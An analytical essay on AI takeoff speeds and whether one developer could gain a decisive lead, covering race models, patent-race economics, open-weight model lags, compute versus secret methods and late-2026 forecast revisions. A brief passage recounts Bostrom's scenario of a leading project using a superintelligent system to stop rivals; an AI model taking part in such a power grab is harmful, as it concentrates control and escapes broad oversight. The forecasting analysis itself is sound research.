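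Of Naam's claims, the one that has held up worst is that there were no signs of runaway acceleration. Naam published it in September, before METR reported that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed and OpenAI's loss was falling seven times as fast, and before some forecasters shortened their timelines partly because of such evidence. None of this is runaway acceleration, as Naam could reply, but it is what we would see from a strengthening feedback loop that had not yet crossed the threshold, or from one that was about to level off. Naam also concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that better data could change the answer.

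Progress could be very fast even if Naam is right. Eth and Davidson work through a case in which AI has taken over all software research and the first doubling takes a month. With returns of 0.7, each doubling takes about 35 per cent longer than the last, but the first five take only about ten months and make the software 32 times as good. Naam, too, expects AI to improve incredibly rapidly compared with nearly any other technology. The economist Noah Smith, who published Naam's article and is agnostic about its conclusion, doubts that the difference matters much in practice, because AI is already superhuman in many respects and may soon be so in most.

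## When can one team get far ahead of the rest?

Progress doesn't have to sustain its own acceleration to turn a short head start into a large difference in ability. If capability grows g-fold each year and one team leads by L years, then

leader's capability ÷ follower's capability = g^L

If capability triples every year, a team with a six-month lead is 1.7 times as capable as its follower, and the follower would need about two years to make up a tenfold difference. If capability grows a hundredfold every year, the same lead makes the team 10 times as capable, and the follower would need six months to make up that difference. A decisive strategic advantage requires both a large difference in capability and enough time to use it before rivals catch up.

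### How steps and routes affect a race

Suppose two teams work through the same series of advances, and each is always equally likely to make the next one. If the leader needs one more advance and the follower needs two, the follower wins only by making the next two, which happens 25 per cent of the time. If the leader needs nine more and the follower ten, the follower wins 41 per cent of the time, because there are more chances for the order to reverse.

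| Advances the leader still needs | Follower, one step behind, wins if the teams are equally fast | Follower wins if the leader is 1.5 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 16% |
| 9 | 41% | 13% |
| 50 | 46% | 2% |

When many advances remain, a small lead therefore gives almost no advantage between equally fast teams. If one team is faster, it is almost certain to win, because luck averages out over many steps. A slower team that starts level or slightly behind has its best chance when only one large advance remains. An equally fast follower can catch up only if luck affects how long each advance takes. If every advance took exactly a month, a team one advance behind would always finish a month late.

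Followers are also more likely to catch up when there are several routes to a capability. If a rival has a 10 per cent chance of finding any given route, its chance of finding at least one of ten is 65 per cent. A leader also has to stay ahead of every rival. With five such rivals, the chance that at least one finds a route is 41 per cent if there is one route and over 99 per cent if there are ten. These figures assume that each attempt succeeds or fails independently. If a rival lacks a skill that all ten routes require, the extra routes don't help it.

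### Bostrom's argument and Kokotajlo's hoarders

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that the chance of a decisive lead depends mainly on how long takeoff lasts compared with the gap between projects. The leading project in a technological race has typically been a few months to a few years ahead of the next. If takeoff lasts only days or weeks, the leader will probably finish before the second project starts, and could then use its superintelligent system to stop the others. If takeoff lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time. If it lasts months, either outcome is possible.

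Hanson replied that progress comes from the whole world economy. A project buys most of its tools from others and builds on their ideas, while its own ideas spread through trade, copying and staff who change jobs. To get far ahead, it would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined.

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, tried to show that this last step doesn't follow. He accepted Christiano's picture of a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and still gave at least a 30 per cent chance that one project could dominate the rest. A country 30 years ahead of the rest during the past few centuries could probably have conquered the world. The best fleets of 1850, for instance, were obsolete by 1860. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of four months to three years should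 be enough, and companies sometimes have leads that long.

To explain how a project might keep such a lead, Kokotajlo imagined projects that discover innovations from a shared technology graph. Each project chooses whether to publish or hoard each innovation, and can use its own secrets plus everything public. If 100 projects each find one innovation a month and all but one publish, after a year the hoarder can use 1,200 innovations and everyone else 1,188. The hoarder found only 1 per cent of them but has the largest stock, because it uses the others' innovations without sharing its own. If a larger stock also speeds up research, the gap should widen.

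Kokotajlo expected secrecy to hold long enough for one team to get far ahead. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build a bomb. Britain failed to keep its early industrial machines to itself, but secrets leak much more easily from a whole economy than from one company. Investors had also funded companies such as DeepMind through years of losses, so a project might not have to sell its best ideas to survive.

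A few months later, Kokotajlo found a mistake in this argument. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* explains that he had confused a lead measured in hoarded ideas with a lead measured in time. In the example above, the hoarder is 12 ideas ahead, but the other projects gain 99 ideas a month, so in less than four days they will have as many as the hoarder has now.

Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. If every project keeps its advances to itself, the distance between the cars grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If the leader produces only 10 per cent of its progress itself and takes the other 90 per cent from public research, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars. The distance between them still grows slightly, but the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically.

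Suppose a leader holds 36 secret ideas while public research produces one idea a month, which gives it a three-year lead. Once public research produces ten a month, the same 36 ideas give it a lead of less than four months. To be three years ahead again, the leader would need 360 secrets, and if it finds one a month by itself, the other 324 would take 27 years. At the old pace, 360 secrets would have been a 30-year lead. So faster progress reduces how many years ahead a project needs to be, but not how many secret ideas it needs.

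Kokotajlo decided that the original argument was wrong, although its conclusion might still be right. He still thought that leads of a few months to a few years could be decisive, and that a company doing 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a multi-year takeoff would probably get far enough ahead. He also expected leaks and spying to speed up less than AI research, which would make hoarding innovations easier than it was during the Industrial Revolution. Christiano agreed that a major nation could pull ahead of the others, but not that a company could. A company that refuses to sell its innovations loses revenue, and rivals that do sell theirs can spend the money on more research.

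### How long a follower takes to catch up

Copying makes a follower faster but also dependent on the leader. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that advances partly through its own research and partly through copying, which closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month. If the leader stops, copying alone closes 72 per cent of the gap in a year, but it closes less each month, so the follower has to close the rest through its own research. In Gan's main example, a follower six months behind gets 81 per cent of its initial progress from copying and needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped.

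Gan took the 12-month figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the model's settings to match it, so the figure is an input rather than a finding. The example still shows that two followers with the same lag can be in very different positions. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader, and so relies more on its own research, it catches up in 4.4 months rather than 12. The usual measure of lag, how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, can't distinguish these cases.

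### What economists say about races for patents

Economists have studied similar races since the 1970s, mostly with models of two firms competing for one patent. In the earliest models, a firm's past research doesn't affect its current chance of success, so neither firm can be ahead and the models don't help explain leads.

In 1983, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues showed in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that if experience matters, a lead of a single day can end the race. They assume that the patent is worth pursuing for one firm but not for two, and that the follower can never overtake the leader in experience. If both firms kept going, the leader would at some point know enough to expect a profit even with the follower still in the race. The follower, a day behind, would still expect a loss and quit. Both firms can foresee this, so the follower quits at the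 start.

A one-day lead is no longer decisive if the follower has a chance to leapfrog. Fudenberg and colleagues give two ways that can happen. The research may have several stages, so a follower who gets lucky in the first can enter the second ahead. Or firms may learn about each other's progress only after a delay, which lets a follower catch up before the leader can react. As that delay shrinks to nothing, the one-day lead becomes decisive again. In both cases, firms that are nearly level compete hard, but a firm that falls far enough behind drops out.

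Secrecy keeps rivals from copying the methods of a leader in AI. But if everyone is secretive, the leader can't see how close its rivals are, and the rivals have more reason to keep competing.

Later models disagree about whether leaders pull away. In *Racing with Uncertainty*, Harris and Vickers (1987) found that the leader makes a greater effort than the follower, and that both try harder as the gap narrows. Leads therefore tend to grow. In the two-stage model of *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices*, the leader also invests more, while the follower is more likely to choose a risky line of research over a safe one that takes the same effort on average. The risk makes sense because a safe approach would mostly keep the follower behind.

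Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In this model, a firm's accumulated knowledge can produce the discovery even if the firm does little new work, so a firm that knows a lot has less reason to work hard. The follower eventually works harder than the leader, although it may work less early on if knowledge brings increasing returns. Doraszelski's example is the race to sequence the human genome. After Celera Genomics challenged the publicly funded Human Genome Project in 1998, the project moved its target date two years earlier and sped up sharply. Celera, which had started as the underdog, still finished a draft first.

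The laboratory evidence doesn't favour the idea that leaders pull away. In an experiment based on Harris and Vickers's model, also called *Racing with uncertainty*, leaders invested more than followers only when the followers were far behind, and the race did not come close to monopoly as the gap widened. People in a short experiment may behave differently from companies with billions of dollars at stake.

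AI also differs from these models because a company in second place can still make money. Several companies sell access to similar AI models, so a follower rarely has to choose between winning everything and quitting. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, studied how users rate and choose language models and found that developers improve most in the categories where they lag. The top of the rankings has become more crowded, though developers have kept some of their own strengths. This looks more like the catching up Doraszelski describes than like a leader pulling away. However, the study covers only released models, and a company's largest lead might be in a model it keeps private.

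### Do rivals usually find the same thing?

If several people often make the same invention at about the same time, a lead based on one invention shouldn't last long. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 inventions that more than one person made independently. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough researchers turn to the problem.

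Separate inventors arrived at some of the best-known inventions at about the same time. The writer Brian Potter, quoted in (Roughly) Daily, mentions that Alexander Graham Bell reached the patent office only a few hours before Elisha Gray, who had also developed a telephone. Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan both patented light bulbs in 1880, and Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce both patented integrated circuits in 1959.

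*The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, by the legal scholar Mark Lemley, claims that in surveys of hundreds of significant technologies, two or more teams had independently invented almost every one at nearly the same time. This goes further than a list of shared inventions, which doesn't show how many other inventions had only one inventor. Lemley adds that the exceptions often came from accidents or experimental errors rather than deliberate attempts to invent.

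In *A Critique of Mark Lemley's "The Myth of the Sole Inventor"* (2011), Howells and Katznelson use patents and court decisions of the time to argue that Lemley got the facts wrong about Edison, the Wright brothers, James Watt's steam engine, the early motor car and Alexander Fleming's discovery of penicillin. In *Lemley Responds* (2011), Lemley replied that these inventors still made important but incremental contributions, often at about the same time as others who are now less famous.

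Part of this disagreement is about what counts as the same invention. The more broadly one describes an invention, the fewer inventors look unique. For a lead in AI, the broad description is the relevant one, because a rival can catch up with a different design that works as well.

Even if Lemley is right, simultaneous invention is better evidence that many teams were searching than that many approaches would have worked. Suppose only one idea will work, and 20 teams each have an independent 10 per cent chance of finding it this year. If any team finds it, there is about a 70 per cent chance that at least two do. In the history of technology, "simultaneous" inventions can also be several years apart. When capability grows a hundredfold a year, a team that is two years ahead has 10,000 times the capability of the team behind it.

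### Two laboratories with the same results

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of a theorem called VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). The theorem is an algebraic counterpart of the conjecture P ≠ NP and had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns the permanent of a matrix, which is the same sum as the determinant but without the minus signs. A computer can calculate a determinant with fairly few additions and multiplications, but the theorem rules this out for the permanent as matrices get larger. Both companies also released versions of their proofs for a proof-checking program.

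The following month, the two companies announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) says they made the discoveries while testing unreleased models. They did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods.

These coincidences suggest that neither company was far ahead in mathematics. If one had been two years ahead, it could probably have proved the theorem long before the other. But release dates are an imperfect guide to who found something first. A company that is still checking a proof has a reason to publish quickly once a rival does, while one that has found a weakness in cryptography has good reasons to wait. A fair comparison would also count the results that only one company has found.

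Two laboratories solving the same problem is much weaker evidence that the problem has many solutions if their models are similar. Suppose a problem has either one route to a solution or ten, and each laboratory has a 10 per cent chance of finding any given route. If the laboratories work independently, both succeed 1 per cent of the time with one route and 42 per cent of the time with ten, so seeing both succeed favours ten routes by 42 to 1. If their models are so similar that they always find the same routes, both succeed 10 per cent of the time with one route and 65 per cent of the time with ten. Seeing both succeed then favours ten routes by only 6.5 to 1, the same as seeing one succeed.

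The laboratories' models are far from independent. Both companies train large Transformers on much of the same public text, including decades of research on these problems. Raman and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, developers with similar ways of turning investment into ability will end up with similar strengths. Staff also change jobs and talk to each other, so a hint that an approach works could reach a rival before publication. Even the news that somebody has solved a problem is useful, because it justifies using more computing power to solve it. No public evidence shows that a leak explains either coincidence, but outsiders can't rule one out. For the cryptographic weaknesses, they also can't check whether the two discoveries were the same.

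The number of routes may not matter much here in determining who leads. If two laboratories' models reach a given level of mathematical ability in the same month, both laboratories can solve the problems that require that level, even if each problem has only one solution. The number of routes matters more when a leader tries to block its rivals, as with the patent on backup brakes in the delivery van example.

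### How far behind the followers are

Researchers can measure a lag most easily for *open-weight* models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download. For each such model, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) finds the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index. Epoch AI makes a similar comparison with its own index, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data on the length of tasks models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers only cybersecurity, as does a study by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), summarised in The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. *How far behind are open models?* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't see.

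| Source | What it compares | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Best open-weight model on 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka | Best American one on the same day, Amazon Ergo | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | General capability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| The Decoder, on AISI's study | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 |
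| *How far behind are open models?* | Nine public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Eight private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

Most of these lags are between three and ten months. Followers look about four months closer on public benchmarks than on private ones, perhaps because some developers train their models to do well on the public ones. The lag also depends on the date it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, only because 29 days had passed.

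There is no clear trend in how far open models lag behind closed ones. AISI found that the lag in cybersecurity had shrunk, while an earlier estimate by Epoch AI put the general lag at three months rather than four. Mozilla estimates that the length of tasks models can complete doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but Mozilla also notes that the gap resets with every release cycle.

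These lags have so far meant modest differences in capability. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, a leader 4.4 months ahead can handle tasks 1.74 times as long. Epoch's four-month lag corresponds to eight points on its index. Cunningham and colleagues used a relation in which tripling training compute adds about seven points, so an eight-point gain would take about 3.5 times as much compute. AISI still considers the lag important because it gives defenders with access to the best closed models time to prepare before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards.

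The leading closed developers are even closer to one another. In Epoch's data, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had the highest score on 5 February 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro passed it on 19 February, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro took the lead back on 5 March. Less than two points separated the three, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was less than a point behind GPT-5.3 Codex. The uncertainty range for each score is over ten points wide, so even their order is doubtful.

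All these comparisons use released models. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased ones, and the discoveries in cryptography came from models that the public could not use. A small lag also doesn't show how quickly followers could advance alone. If they rely on published ideas and imitating the leader's products, as Gan's follower does, they could stay within a few months of the leader but need much longer to overtake it.

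### Secret methods or more computing power?

How long a lead lasts depends partly on its source. A rival can quickly copy a secret method if somebody leaks it, but to match a lead in computing power it has to pay for chips and wait for factories to make them. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the effects of methods and computing power. They collected data on the training computation of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They then estimated how much of the difference in scores came from computing power, progress shared by the whole field, the developer's own methods and features specific to each model.

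Computing power explained 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier. The normalised score rose from 30 per cent for Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model at the start of the period, to 85 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best at the end, while training computation grew about 5,000-fold. The table below gives each contribution in log-odds, a scale on which tenfold more computing adds 0.79.

| Source of the change | Contribution in log-odds |
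|---|---|
| More computing power | +2.9 |
| Progress shared by all developers | +0.7 |
| Difference between the two developers' methods | +0.3 |
| Features of the individual models | −1.3 |
| Total, after rounding | +2.5 |

On this estimate, OpenAI's methods were equivalent to slightly more than doubling Meta's computing power, which is far less than a factor of 5,000. Secret methods mattered much more for small models, where some developers needed up to 61 times less computation than others to get the same score. Mertens and colleagues conclude that secrets mainly help developers make cheap, efficient models, and that no company or country is likely to stay ahead at the frontier without better access to computing power.

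The evidence is weakest for the companies that matter most to this question. OpenAI's methods appear to make its computation about ten times as effective as that of small developers, but the standard error is nearly as large as the estimate, so the data are compatible with no advantage or a much bigger one. The same is true of Anthropic and xAI. These companies rarely publish how much computation they use, so Mertens and colleagues had to rely on outside estimates for their models. Leaving those models out didn't change the main conclusion, but it also removed most of the frontier models.

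Their method could also count gains from ideas as gains from computing power, because it assumes that tenfold more computing helps every developer equally. Gundlach and colleagues found that the most important advances help most at large scale, so a secret technique of that kind would show up mainly in the results of companies with large budgets. The method also gives each company one fixed advantage, so a secret that a company discovers partway through the period counts as a feature of the individual model. Those features varied so much that, within the same company, models near the top of the range used computation 41 times as effectively as models near the bottom.

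If a lead comes mainly from computing power, it should last as long as the difference in budgets does. At the 4.1-fold yearly growth of recent years, a developer with a third of the leader's computing power is about nine months behind, which is close to the larger lags for open-weight models. If leaders instead keep important methods secret, followers will catch up more slowly than such calculations suggest. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) raises this possibility about its own model, which assumes that better hardware and algorithms benefit everyone.

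The study by Mertens and colleagues ends in March 2025 and leaves out reasoning models, so it can't show what happens once AI does much of a laboratory's research. A company that keeps its best research model to itself could then make and keep a growing share of the field's progress, which is the condition in Kokotajlo's revised view for one team to get far ahead. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed is consistent with this, but Anthropic withheld much of the evidence because it might help other developers. If Anthropic's rivals have sped up just as much, they remain the same number of months behind, although the gap in capability grows.

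## Can the structure be known before the advances are made?

Most questions about takeoff, including how long a lead lasts, would be easier to answer if forecasters knew the whole technology graph. Researchers can reconstruct parts of the graph for past inventions, but AI forecasters have to guess the remaining advances from those already made.

In *Serendipity and strategy in rapid innovation*, Fink, Reeves and colleagues (2016) studied three fields for which they had a full list of products. They imagined an inventor who acquires one component at a time and can make any product on the list after acquiring all its components. A component's *usefulness* is the number of products containing it that the inventor can make.

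This number changes as the inventor acquires other components, because complex products become possible later than simple ones. A cook with a random third of all ingredients can make about a third of the recipes that need one ingredient, a ninth of those that need two and a twenty-seventh of those that need three. With n components in stock, the average number of products that contain a given component and have s components altogether grows roughly as

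n^(s−1)

So if the cook triples the number of ingredients, the number of three-ingredient recipes that use cayenne grows about ninefold, and the number of eight-ingredient ones grows about 2,187-fold. With 127 ingredients, the cook can make 89 recipes that use cocoa and only 43 that use cayenne. With all 381, the cook can make 7,950 that use cayenne and 4,801 that use cocoa, because cayenne recipes are longer, with an average of 10.6 ingredients compared with 7.2 for cocoa.

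Fink and colleagues then compared two strategies. A short-sighted inventor always adds the component that is most useful now, and a far-sighted one adds the component that will be most useful at the end.

| | Components | Products | Does the order of usefulness change? | Which strategy is ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 26 letters | 79,258 English words | Hardly | Almost no difference |
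| Food | 381 ingredients | 56,498 recipes | Somewhat | Short-sighted by twofold at first, far-sighted by twofold later |
| Software | 993 development tools | 1,158 products | A lot | Short-sighted by about tenfold at first, far-sighted later |

Looking ahead therefore helps only if the order changes and the inventor can survive a poor start. An AI company that looked ahead might seem behind for years and then overtake its rivals without any large insight at the end. Multi-query attention is a real example of a component that was worth little until language models grew.

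The far-sighted inventor in this comparison knows every product in advance, but no forecaster of AI does. Fink and colleagues also tried forecasting with less information. Using only the 597 recipes possible in the small kitchen, they applied the scaling rule above and predicted 3,569 recipes with cayenne and 1,485 with cocoa in the full kitchen. Both figures are two to three times too low, but they correctly rank cayenne above cocoa.

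That success depended on a single eight-ingredient recipe, which supplies 2,187 of the 3,569 predicted for cayenne. Without it, the forecast for cayenne would have been 1,382, and cocoa would have stayed ahead. The forecast was this sensitive to one recipe even with a fixed list of recipes and a known number of ingredients still to come, and forecasters of AI have neither.

### Counting the breakthroughs that remain

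A cruder approach is to count the large advances still missing. In *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, Martin and Eth suggest that AI has had three major paradigms (hand-coded knowledge, deep search and deep learning) and perhaps ten times as many decent-sized breakthroughs, such as the Transformer. They use this history to define three ranges for how much remains before human-level AI.

| | New paradigms | New breakthroughs |
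|---|---|---|
| Few | 0–2 | 0–9 |
| Intermediate | 3–9 | 10–100 |
| Huge number | More than 10 | More than 100 |

Martin and Eth admit that they have not settled what a fundamental breakthrough is, and the definition can decide whether the number remaining is few or intermediate. They cite the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who listed four things that AI still needed: understanding of language or common sense, learning that accumulates as human culture does, the discovery of hierarchy, and the management of its own mental activity. If each is one breakthrough, four remain, which is few. If each takes ten, 40 remain, which is intermediate. Martin and Eth assume that breakthroughs are about equal in size, so the last one would supply 25 per cent of the remaining progress on the first count and 2.5 per cent on the second, even though the work left to do is the same.

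Language models have since achieved much of the first item on Russell's list. One could credit this to a single breakthrough, the Transformer, or to the Transformer and dozens of later changes that made large models practical to train.

Martin and Eth also partly base their count of remaining breakthroughs on the expected date of human-level AI. This is reasonable, since a short wait suggests that few breakthroughs remain. But someone who then cites the low count as a reason to expect human-level AI soon is using the same evidence twice.

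### What ten smooth years show

Even if nobody can count the missing advances, past progress may show whether AI tends to improve in sudden jumps. How much it shows depends on when each theory predicts a jump.

Suppose someone gives a 10 per cent probability to a theory on which AI has a 10 per cent chance of jumping each year, and 90 per cent to a theory on which it never jumps. Ten years then pass without a jump. The first theory gave this a chance of 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, and the second gave it 100 per cent. The new probability of the first theory is

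0.1 × 0.35 / (0.1 × 0.35 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.04

Ten smooth years have cut it from 10 per cent to about 4.

If the first theory is instead that AI jumps only when somebody finds the last missing piece, then until that happens it predicts smooth progress as strongly as the rival theory does. Its probability therefore stays at 10 per cent after ten smooth years, or even after fifty.

Hanson's appeal to past trends is therefore a strong argument against anyone who expects jumps throughout AI development, but a weak one against anyone who expects a single jump at the end. Yudkowsky's complaint that the decisive evidence may come too late is fair for the same reason, because the observation that would best confirm a last-piece theory is the jump itself. Smooth progress before then leaves the theory's probability unchanged, so its supporters have to justify that probability in some other way. They could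 start from AI Impacts' estimate that large jumps supplied 14 per cent of past progress, or from the comparison with chimpanzees.

One jump can be much stronger evidence than one smooth year. If the rival theory allows a 1 per cent chance of a jump each year instead of none, a single jump raises the probability of the theory that expects frequent jumps from 10 to 53 per cent. It then takes about 24 smooth years to bring that probability back down to 10 per cent. Hanson argued in his reply about AlphaGo Zero that one big lump shouldn't change anyone's mind much, but this is true only if both sides expected lumps of that size about equally often.

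### Who predicted better?

A theory about the last step can still be tested if its supporters also make predictions about earlier steps, as Hanson and Yudkowsky both did. About fifteen years after their debate began, one reader went through some 700 pages of it and asked, for each prediction, whether a believer in Hanson's view or in Yudkowsky's would have been more surprised by what happened.

| Issue | Hanson | Yudkowsky | Who was closer, according to this reader |
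|---|---|---|---|
| Cyc, a hand-built database of facts | Promising | Nearly worthless | Yudkowsky |
| AI or brain emulation first? | Emulation, by a small margin | AI | Yudkowsky |
| Sharing knowledge and improvements between AI systems | Easier as designs become standard | Hard, so gains stay with one project | Hanson |
| Computing power | Very important | Much less important than algorithms | Hanson |
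| Knowledge that people have built up | Essential | A better design could quickly replace it | Unclear |
| Insights still needed | A few large ones and a great many small ones | About ten, or perhaps one or two important ones | Unclear, but leaning towards Hanson |

The reader put Hanson slightly ahead overall. Yudkowsky was most clearly wrong about computing power. He had guessed that a 2008 desktop computer could probably run a mind about as capable as a person's, but progress since 2012 has depended on enormous amounts of computing.

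Others judged the same debate differently. One commenter thought Yudkowsky was right about sharing, because developers mostly train each new system from scratch. Another thought he came off better overall, apart from a few plain mistakes such as dismissing large, simple neural networks. Yudkowsky himself has claimed that GPT-3 supported his side, since a simple design turned out to work across many subjects, but the reader couldn't find a clear prediction of this in the debate. A third commenter concluded that if people still disagree about how to score a prediction after the event, it may never have been precise enough to count as a prediction.

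The scoring is weakest on the number of insights, which matters most for the structure of technology. The reader leaned towards Hanson partly because Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, had described GPT-4 as better than GPT-3 in a hundred small ways. But both models are Transformers, so comparing them leaves out the Transformer itself, the largest advance that anyone has measured. A commenter similarly objected that the Transformer's key idea was very simple, and that GPT-4 differs from GPT-3 mainly in the computing and engineering behind it.

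Hanson's better record of predictions about sharing and computing power is evidence against the idea that one project in a basement could outpace the rest of the world. But none of the six predictions was about whether the last step to superhuman AI would be large.

### The revised forecasts of November 2026

In November 2026 several well-known forecasters moved their dates forward within about a week of each other. The AI Futures Project had been tracking its own accuracy. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measured progress was running at about 65 per cent of the pace in their scenario *AI 2027*, a figure they later raised to about 75 per cent. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their timelines had shortened only slightly.

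Less than three months later, the group brought forward its forecast for a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given a 50 per cent chance that it would arrive before 2029. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down a great deal.

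Their largest reason was METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI's contribution made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it had been historically. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given a speed-up that large by November less than a 4 per cent chance.

Lifland and colleagues responded partly by extending simple trends, such as the growth in how much AI helps with research, which gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. They also reran their model and kept only the simulated histories that matched METR's estimate. In half of those, the superhuman researcher arrived by February 2027. This last date deserves the least weight, because a model that gave under 4 per cent probability to what happened may well have wrong assumptions, and selecting the few runs that fit doesn't correct them. They could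 infer from METR's estimate that something in their picture of AI research was wrong, but they looked for the error and reached no strong conclusion.

In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at perhaps one in three if developers don't slow down. His main reason was that companies are automating more and more of AI development. The new forecast changed his timing more than his theory. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz remarks in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that, apart from the timing, Christiano might have described much the same future in 2016.

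Patel (2026) revised his forecast for superintelligence partly because of an argument about structure. Earlier in the year he would have guessed that it was most of a decade away or more, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* he expects it by 2030 and possibly in 2027. Some of his evidence concerns speed, including METR's report and Anthropic's figures for the share of its research that Claude leads, which rose from under 1 per cent in February to over 26 per cent in August.

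The structural part of Patel's argument starts from mathematics, where AI has solved hundreds of important problems, largely through persistence and by connecting ideas from different fields. Patel thinks AI research has even more problems that can be solved this way, because a company can use a new method that works without a theory of why it does. His example is the Transformer, which he says researchers could have invented two years earlier, since they already knew about attention, the mechanism it is built on.

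If Patel is right, much of the remaining work is wide and shallow, made up of many advances that depend little on one another, and a large number of AI researchers could work through it quickly. But it is far easier in hindsight to see that the Transformer's components were available. The example also supports the other side, because if many capable researchers missed such a valuable combination for two years, they may be missing another one now.

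Other reactions were mostly about speed. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that superintelligence could follow within a year if the acceleration compounds. METR's measurements don't establish whether it will. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought that people should have revised their forecasts months earlier and that some were now overreacting. Naam (2026), who was more sceptical, compared forecasts with AI companies' own records in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. At an 80 per cent success rate, projections from benchmarks implied that agents could complete tasks 33 times as long as those OpenAI's agents managed in real work, and 41 times as long as those Google's managed.

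Forecasts of the speed of AI progress have a poor record. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that nearly everyone had expected slower progress, with AI company leaders the main exception. In 2020, Cotra estimated how much computing human-level AI would need by comparing it with brains and evolution. That forecast may have been more accurate about the computing needed than about the speed of progress. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the estimates fit the progress since then well, but the predicted date, around the middle of the century, now looks much too late.

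### Why experts read the same data differently

In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, held a workshop on automating AI research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants with strong views fell into two camps, one expecting rapid progress to very advanced AI and the other expecting a plateau. The two camps often talked past each other because they understood how research works differently.

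Toner and colleagues describe four such scenarios. AI might take over more and more of the research, with each gain helping to produce the next. It might take over the research, but each gain might contribute too little to the next for progress to keep accelerating. Some tasks might be hard to automate and limit the overall pace, as in Amdahl's law. Or research might keep requiring new kinds of work that only people can do.

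Each camp can explain away facts that don't fit its view. When AI models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, one side could blame limited intelligence and the other a lack of good software tools. When AI automates more tasks, one side can expect the remaining tasks to follow, while the other can reply that developers have automated the tasks that are easiest to specify and check.

New evidence can leave such a disagreement intact even if everyone reasons perfectly. Suppose one expert gives an intelligence explosion a 20 per cent chance and another gives it 50, and both agree that a doubling in research speed is twice as likely if an explosion is coming as if one is not. After seeing the doubling, they would update to 33 and 67 per cent, slightly further apart than before. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion Patel recorded in late November (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo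 put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50 per cent, while the AI researcher Ege Erdil put it at about 20 and gave 2040 as his median date for full automation.

The most informative evidence may also come late. Toner and colleagues describe AI research as a ladder with four rungs: engineering, running experiments, having ideas, and setting the direction of research. Full automation requires all four, but there may be little data on the top two until shortly before it happens. When they wrote, they knew of no benchmark for either. TasteVal, which tests how well models design experiments, has since covered part of the third rung.

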